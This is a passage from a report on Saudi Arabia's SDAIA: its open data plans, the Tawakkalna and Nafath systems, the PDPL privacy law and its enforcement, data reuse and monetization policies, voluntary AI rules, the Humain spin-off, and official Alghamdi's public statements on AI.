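Open data is the only area where SDAIA planned a specific change for the second half of the decade. Between 2020 and 2025 it would write a policy, get government bodies to store data in readable formats, and publish data sets from selected ministries. From 2025 it would introduce "open data by default", which would require every government body to publish its data unless doing so endangered security or privacy.

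The growth of the national open data platform fits this plan. In 2024 the platform had about 8,700 data sets from more than 230 organisations, and by June 2025 it had 11,439 from 289. TRENDS MENA gives a later, undated count of more than 18,679 data sets from over 338 organisations. SDAIA's open data policy also includes "open by default" among its principles.

SDAIA can put pressure on agencies that lag behind. Saudi Arabia's submission to a UN commission, published by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), describes a National Data Index that scores government bodies on how they manage data and whether they comply with the standards. Whether publication became compulsory for the whole government in 2025 is still unconfirmed. The number of published data sets does not settle the question, because it does not show how much data agencies have withheld, and an agency can raise its count by splitting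 one large file into many.

The 2020 strategy appears to still be in force. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists it for Saudi Arabia, and Saudipedia presents the strategy's targets as current. SDAIA may have revised its plans internally, but no published replacement has been confirmed.

### Criticism of the plan, and what SDAIA published later

A week after the launch, Albright Stonebridge Group wrote that the strategy gave "limited concrete detail" about how SDAIA would carry it out. The consultancy expected the detail to come later, especially in the plans SDAIA had promised for the five priority sectors. The National Cybersecurity Authority was already working this way, adding rules for individual sectors to its general ones. The consultancy advised companies in the priority sectors to approach officials before the plans were finished.

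The criticism was fair. SDAIA gave no budget in the document, put no agency in charge of any of the fifteen tracks and set no interim targets for 2025, when its roadmap ended. It promised "a wide range" of progress indicators but did not list them. Without interim targets, an outsider cannot tell whether a target for 2030 is on schedule.

Much of what SDAIA has published since then concerns rules. Its spokesman told Al-Eqtisadiah in September 2026 that work on AI ethics principles began in 2021 and that the kingdom issued them in 2022. The National Data Index followed in 2023. *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework* (Elshaeri, September 2026) reported on a single framework for managing AI risks. These documents cover the strategy's policy and regulation part, where SDAIA could act largely on its own authority. The sector plans and the investment fund depended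 more on ministries and investors, and it is unconfirmed whether SDAIA has published all five plans or set up the fund.

SDAIA also released a "State of AI" report in September 2024, which could have served as a progress report halfway to 2030. No public account that gives a current figure and a method for each of the nine targets has been confirmed.

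## What SDAIA has run and regulated from 2020 to 2026

SDAIA was six months old when the pandemic reached Saudi Arabia in March 2020, and the emergency shaped its first products for the public. According to Saudipedia, it launched two phone apps, Tawakkalna and Tabaud, and Boroog, a secure video service for government meetings. It also ran the video links for the G20 leaders' first online summit that year.

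The two apps handled personal data differently. Tawakkalna began by issuing permits to leave home during curfew. Later it displayed a person's infection and vaccination status, and in 2021 people had to show it to enter shops, offices and other public places. These functions required the app to link a named person to official permit and health records. Tabaud warned people who had been near someone infected. It used a system from Apple and Google in which phones exchange anonymous codes over Bluetooth and check for matches themselves, so the state did not need a central list of who had met whom.

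SDAIA kept the centralised app, Tawakkalna, and turned it into a general app for government services. Users can now carry digital versions of their identity card and driving licence, and deal with many agencies in one place. The current number of users is unconfirmed, but DGA Group puts internet use among people aged 15 to 74 at roughly 99% in 2025, with about 98% using government services online.

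### How the systems fit together

Tawakkalna has to identify its users, and Nafath, SDAIA's national login, identifies people for government services generally. When someone signs in to a government website, the site displays a number. The person selects the same number in the Nafath app and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. This verifies the person's identity, so the website doesn't need to keep its own password for them.

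The National Data Bank and the Deem government cloud operate out of public view. The data bank has more than 150 data sets, which let SDAIA build services on records held by several agencies. Deem provides computing, security and networks to forty government clients. Saudipedia says Deem hosts more than 149 government data centres, which presumably means systems that agencies used to run on their own premises. These figures date from October 2025.

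Sharing these systems saves money and spares people from giving the same details to several offices. But a failure at Nafath could lock people out of many services at once, and a breach of the data bank could expose records from several ministries.

### The data policies and the privacy law

In September 2020, SDAIA adopted its first general rules, five policies for government data. The classification policy classes data as top secret, secret, restricted or public. The others cover personal data, sharing between agencies, public requests for government information, and open data. The policies bind government bodies, and the NDMO checks compliance. The freedom of information policy lets people request public information, but because it is a regulator's policy rather than a law, SDAIA can change it more easily.

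The king enacted the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) by royal decree in September 2021, and it was due to take effect in March 2022. The government postponed it, then amended it in March 2023. The amendments eased limits on sending data abroad and let organisations process some data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest". The law came into force on 14 September 2023, and organisations had another year to comply in full.

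The PDPL covers companies and government bodies. People can ask an organisation what data it holds on them, and it normally has thirty days to answer. An organisation that discovers a leak must tell SDAIA within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the leak is likely to harm them. Organisations that process sensitive data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer. Public bodies, and companies whose main business is processing personal data, must join a national register that SDAIA runs.

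SDAIA can fine an organisation up to SAR 5 million ($1.3 million) for a violation, and double that for a repeat offence. Disclosing sensitive data to cause harm or for personal gain is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to SAR 3 million.

### Enforcement

SDAIA has begun to use these powers. In June 2026 it fined some organisations and warned others, the news site Akhbaar24 reported. The main violations were sending direct marketing without consent, failing to report leaks within 72 hours and failing to appoint a data protection officer. The names of the organisations and the size of the fines are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether SDAIA is pursuing large companies, small ones or government bodies.

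SDAIA's committees made the decisions, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad. Under the law, the authority's president appoints the committees' members, and he or his delegate must approve their decisions. Alghamdi therefore has a formal role in privacy penalties as well as in writing the rules. An organisation can appeal to a court.

SDAIA also wants private firms to do some of the work of checking compliance with the PDPL. In the summer of 2026 it consulted on three sets of standards, according to DGA Group. One sets out how an organisation can earn a certificate of compliance. The other two cover the licences that firms would need to issue those certificates, or to audit and inspect how others process data. Certifiers would have to be established in the kingdom and meet requirements on capital and staff. Outside auditors could find problems that SDAIA misses, but they would depend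 on SDAIA for their licences.

On 6 October 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al Watan reported a consultation on amending the regulation that implements the PDPL, including its provisions on storing personal data. In the same week SDAIA opened a two-month registration period for companies that want to test new products using personal data under its direct supervision, according to Akhbaar24. The scheme should help start-ups that cannot risk misjudging how SDAIA will interpret the law.

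### Reusing government data

Two newer sets of rules govern data after an agency has collected it. The first, on secondary use, permits reuse for research, development, innovation or the public interest, Okaz reports. An applicant needs a legitimate non-profit purpose and official approval, and may receive only the minimum data necessary. Requests go through a "Data Market" platform or another secure channel, and those that serve the public interest have priority. Anyone who disputes a decision can appeal to the NDMO.

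The second is the Data Monetization Policy, which SDAIA issued on 19 June 2026. It lets government bodies earn money from products and services based on their data but forbids them from selling the raw data, according to DGA Group. Companies can use the products only for licensed and approved purposes. A university studying diabetes would probably apply under the secondary use rules, while a company selling a traffic forecast would need to apply under the monetization policy.

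The two policies give SDAIA and other agencies financial and scientific reasons to use more data, while the privacy law (PDPL), which takes precedence, requires them to protect it. Much will depend on how well agencies remove personal details before sharing data, since combining data sets that look anonymous separately can often identify people.

### Rules for AI

SDAIA's rules on AI are weaker than its rules on data. Its 2022 AI ethics principles are only guidance. The business daily Al-Eqtisadiah published two different lists of the seven principles on the same day in September 2026. One report lists fairness, security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency, and accountability, which closely matches SDAIA's published document. The other leaves out reliability and transparency and includes respect for customs and beliefs.

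The National AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2026, is also voluntary. Organisations that follow it score each risk by how likely it is and how much damage it would do, then decide how to treat it and monitor it for as long as the system is in use.

SDAIA consulted on the Responsible AI Policy from April to June 2026. The policy would apply to government, companies, non-profits and individuals. It would sort AI systems by risk, require registration, and introduce audits and ethics labels. It is unconfirmed whether a final version is in force.

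| Instrument | Date | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Five data policies | September 2020 | Yes, government bodies |
| PDPL | In force September 2023 | Yes, with fines and criminal penalties |
| AI ethics principles | 2022 | No |
| Secondary use rules | 2026 | They set conditions for sharing; penalties unconfirmed |
| Data Monetization Policy | June 2026 | Yes, government bodies |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | July 2026 | No |
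| Responsible AI Policy | Consultation April–June 2026 | It would create obligations; final status unconfirmed |
| AI-First Policy | Consultation closed July 2026 | Draft, mainly for government bodies |

None of the AI instruments that DGA Group listed in July 2026 is a law, and Saudi Arabia appears to have no general AI law. AI systems that use personal data still fall under the privacy law, the PDPL, which is therefore the strongest control SDAIA has over AI companies. The PDPL is less useful against harms that do not involve personal data, such as those caused by a faulty factory control system. DGA Group expects binding rules to follow the voluntary ones.

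### One authority with several jobs

The main objection to this arrangement is that SDAIA promotes AI, operates state data systems and polices privacy while answering to the head of government. In September 2026 its chief strategy officer, Abdullah Alkhodairi, promoted AI at a technology conference, saying the country was moving to an "AI-first approach" in which designers consider AI from the start of any new service. Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepFest Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Next Phase of AI Adoption on Third Day* (2026) reports that he promised higher productivity and better services.

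If the National Information Center leaked personal data, it would have to report the leak to SDAIA, its own parent body. A committee whose members Alghamdi appoints would consider any penalty, and he or his delegate would have to approve it. He would also have to answer for the leak as head of the organisation responsible. European Union law avoids this conflict of interest by requiring data protection regulators to be fully independent. The Saudi government has considered moving supervision of the PDPL from SDAIA to the NDMO in the longer term, but the NDMO is part of SDAIA, so the regulator would still not be independent.

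The PDPL also has wide exceptions for the state. Public bodies can process personal data without consent for security purposes or to meet a court's demands. In 2023, Human Rights Watch raised the issue of state access when it urged Microsoft to suspend plans for a data centre in the kingdom. In 2019, it and Amnesty International had criticised Absher, the Interior Ministry portal that the NIC helped to run, because male guardians could use it to allow or forbid women's travel abroad. The government relaxed the travel rules for adult women that August. Absher had made an existing restriction easier to enforce, and a central identity system can do the same for any other restriction the state imposes.

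These criticisms concern Saudi law and an older system. There is no confirmed case of SDAIA misusing data from Tawakkalna or Nafath. This is only mildly reassuring, because Saudi Arabia has no free press or independent rights groups that could investigate, and anyone who found such a case would take a risk by publishing it.

SDAIA justifies central control on grounds of efficiency and national control of data. Its sharing policy is meant to end duplicate records and conflicting sources, and Deem is meant to reduce spending on separate data centres. One authority can also set a single security standard, whereas separate agencies might each set their own. The law also provides safeguards, including deadlines, fines and appeals to a court.

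Efficiency is a good reason to put the state's data systems under one operator, but not to make that operator the privacy regulator as well. The government could keep Nafath, Deem and the data bank together and give enforcement to a separate body with little loss of efficiency. Until it does, the PDPL is likely to protect people better against companies than against the state.

### Humain and the division of work

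Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-backed AI company, on 12 May 2025 and became its chairman. The sovereign wealth fund now owns 51% of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%. Humain took over much of the commercial AI work, including the kingdom's best-known language model.

SDAIA's National Center for AI developed that model, ALLaM, for Arabic and English, and IBM offered it through its AI platform in 2024. ALLaM is now Humain's main model. The company reportedly trained a version with 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on more than 500 billion Arabic tokens (fragments of text). It offers Humain Chat, a free chatbot based on the model. The number of SDAIA researchers who moved to Humain and the terms on which the company received ALLaM are unconfirmed.

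Humain also leads the building of commercial data centres. It plans several gigawatts of capacity and has agreements with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. SDAIA still runs the government's cloud, and Nvidia announced in May 2025 that the authority would install up to 5,000 of its Blackwell chips for AI computing.

In broad terms, Humain sells AI, while SDAIA makes the rules and runs the state's systems. The division is less clear inside government. According to DGA Group, the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a cluster of Nvidia chips from Humain, so ministries can buy computing from the company as well as use SDAIA's cloud.

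The split removed one conflict of interest, because SDAIA no longer has to regulate a leading language model that it also develops. But Humain's chatbot handles personal data, which puts the company under SDAIA's supervision, and the crown prince chairs both organizations. An SDAIA official who wanted to fine Humain would be acting against a company chaired by the head of SDAIA's own board.

### Alghamdi's public positions

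Alghamdi has mostly spoken as an advocate of AI. On 10 March 2026, after cabinet approval, the government declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence". In a statement that Okaz published at length, he said the decision showed the kingdom's commitment to using AI "to serve humanity as a whole". He described AI as a driver of the world economy and listed its uses in health, education, transport, energy and security. He also noted that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab country to join the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. He mentioned SDAIA's work on regulation but gave no warning about the technology.

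He has also talked about ethics through his work with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In July he met its director general, Khaled El-Enany, in Geneva during a UN dialogue on AI governance. They discussed Saudi cooperation with the agency and international partnerships on ethical policies, according to Arab News' *Saudi, UNESCO officials discuss AI cooperation* (2026).

In August the Saudi cabinet approved the statute of the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, which works in Riyadh under UNESCO's auspices. Alghamdi told Okaz that the centre would support research, raise awareness of AI ethics and help develop policy. SDAIA works with it on all three. The link to UNESCO gives the centre some standing outside the Saudi state, but it is not yet clear how free the centre is to criticise SDAIA.

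A month later SDAIA hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. TradeArabia's *Need balanced approach to AI innovation, governance* (2026) summarised Alghamdi's message as a call to balance innovation with sound governance. Hassan's *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (2026) reported that Alghamdi also urged countries to work together and put their shared principles into practice.

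He also used the opening speech to promote the kingdom's record. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he said its Samai programme had taught the basics of AI to more than a million people and the country had accredited over 12,000 specialists and experts. The second figure is the closest official measure of progress towards the strategy's combined goal of 20,000, though it counts accreditations, not jobs.

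He made his clearest comments on risk at a press briefing on 14 September, the day before the speech. He said that AI systems could process huge amounts of information and make decisions at a speed people would struggle to match. He also said that the results could be dangerous if institutions gave these systems consequential decisions without enough oversight. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, he added that the aim was to preserve the human role without slowing innovation.

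This is a change of tone from 2020, when he called the debate about AI's dangers "overly negative". In the opening speech he acknowledged concerns about the rapid development of advanced AI and called for enforceable policies, tools for managing risk and institutions able to apply them. But the danger he described comes from how people use AI. Neither Xinhua nor Al-Eqtisadiah reports any comment from him on whether developers could lose control of advanced systems or whether governments should limit such systems. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, came closer to the subject at the same forum, where he spoke of growing concern about AI safety and control over AI's capabilities.

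Alghamdi's call for enforceable policies also goes further than most of SDAIA's current rules on AI. He cited the national risk framework, which is voluntary for organisations, among the kingdom's achievements that year.
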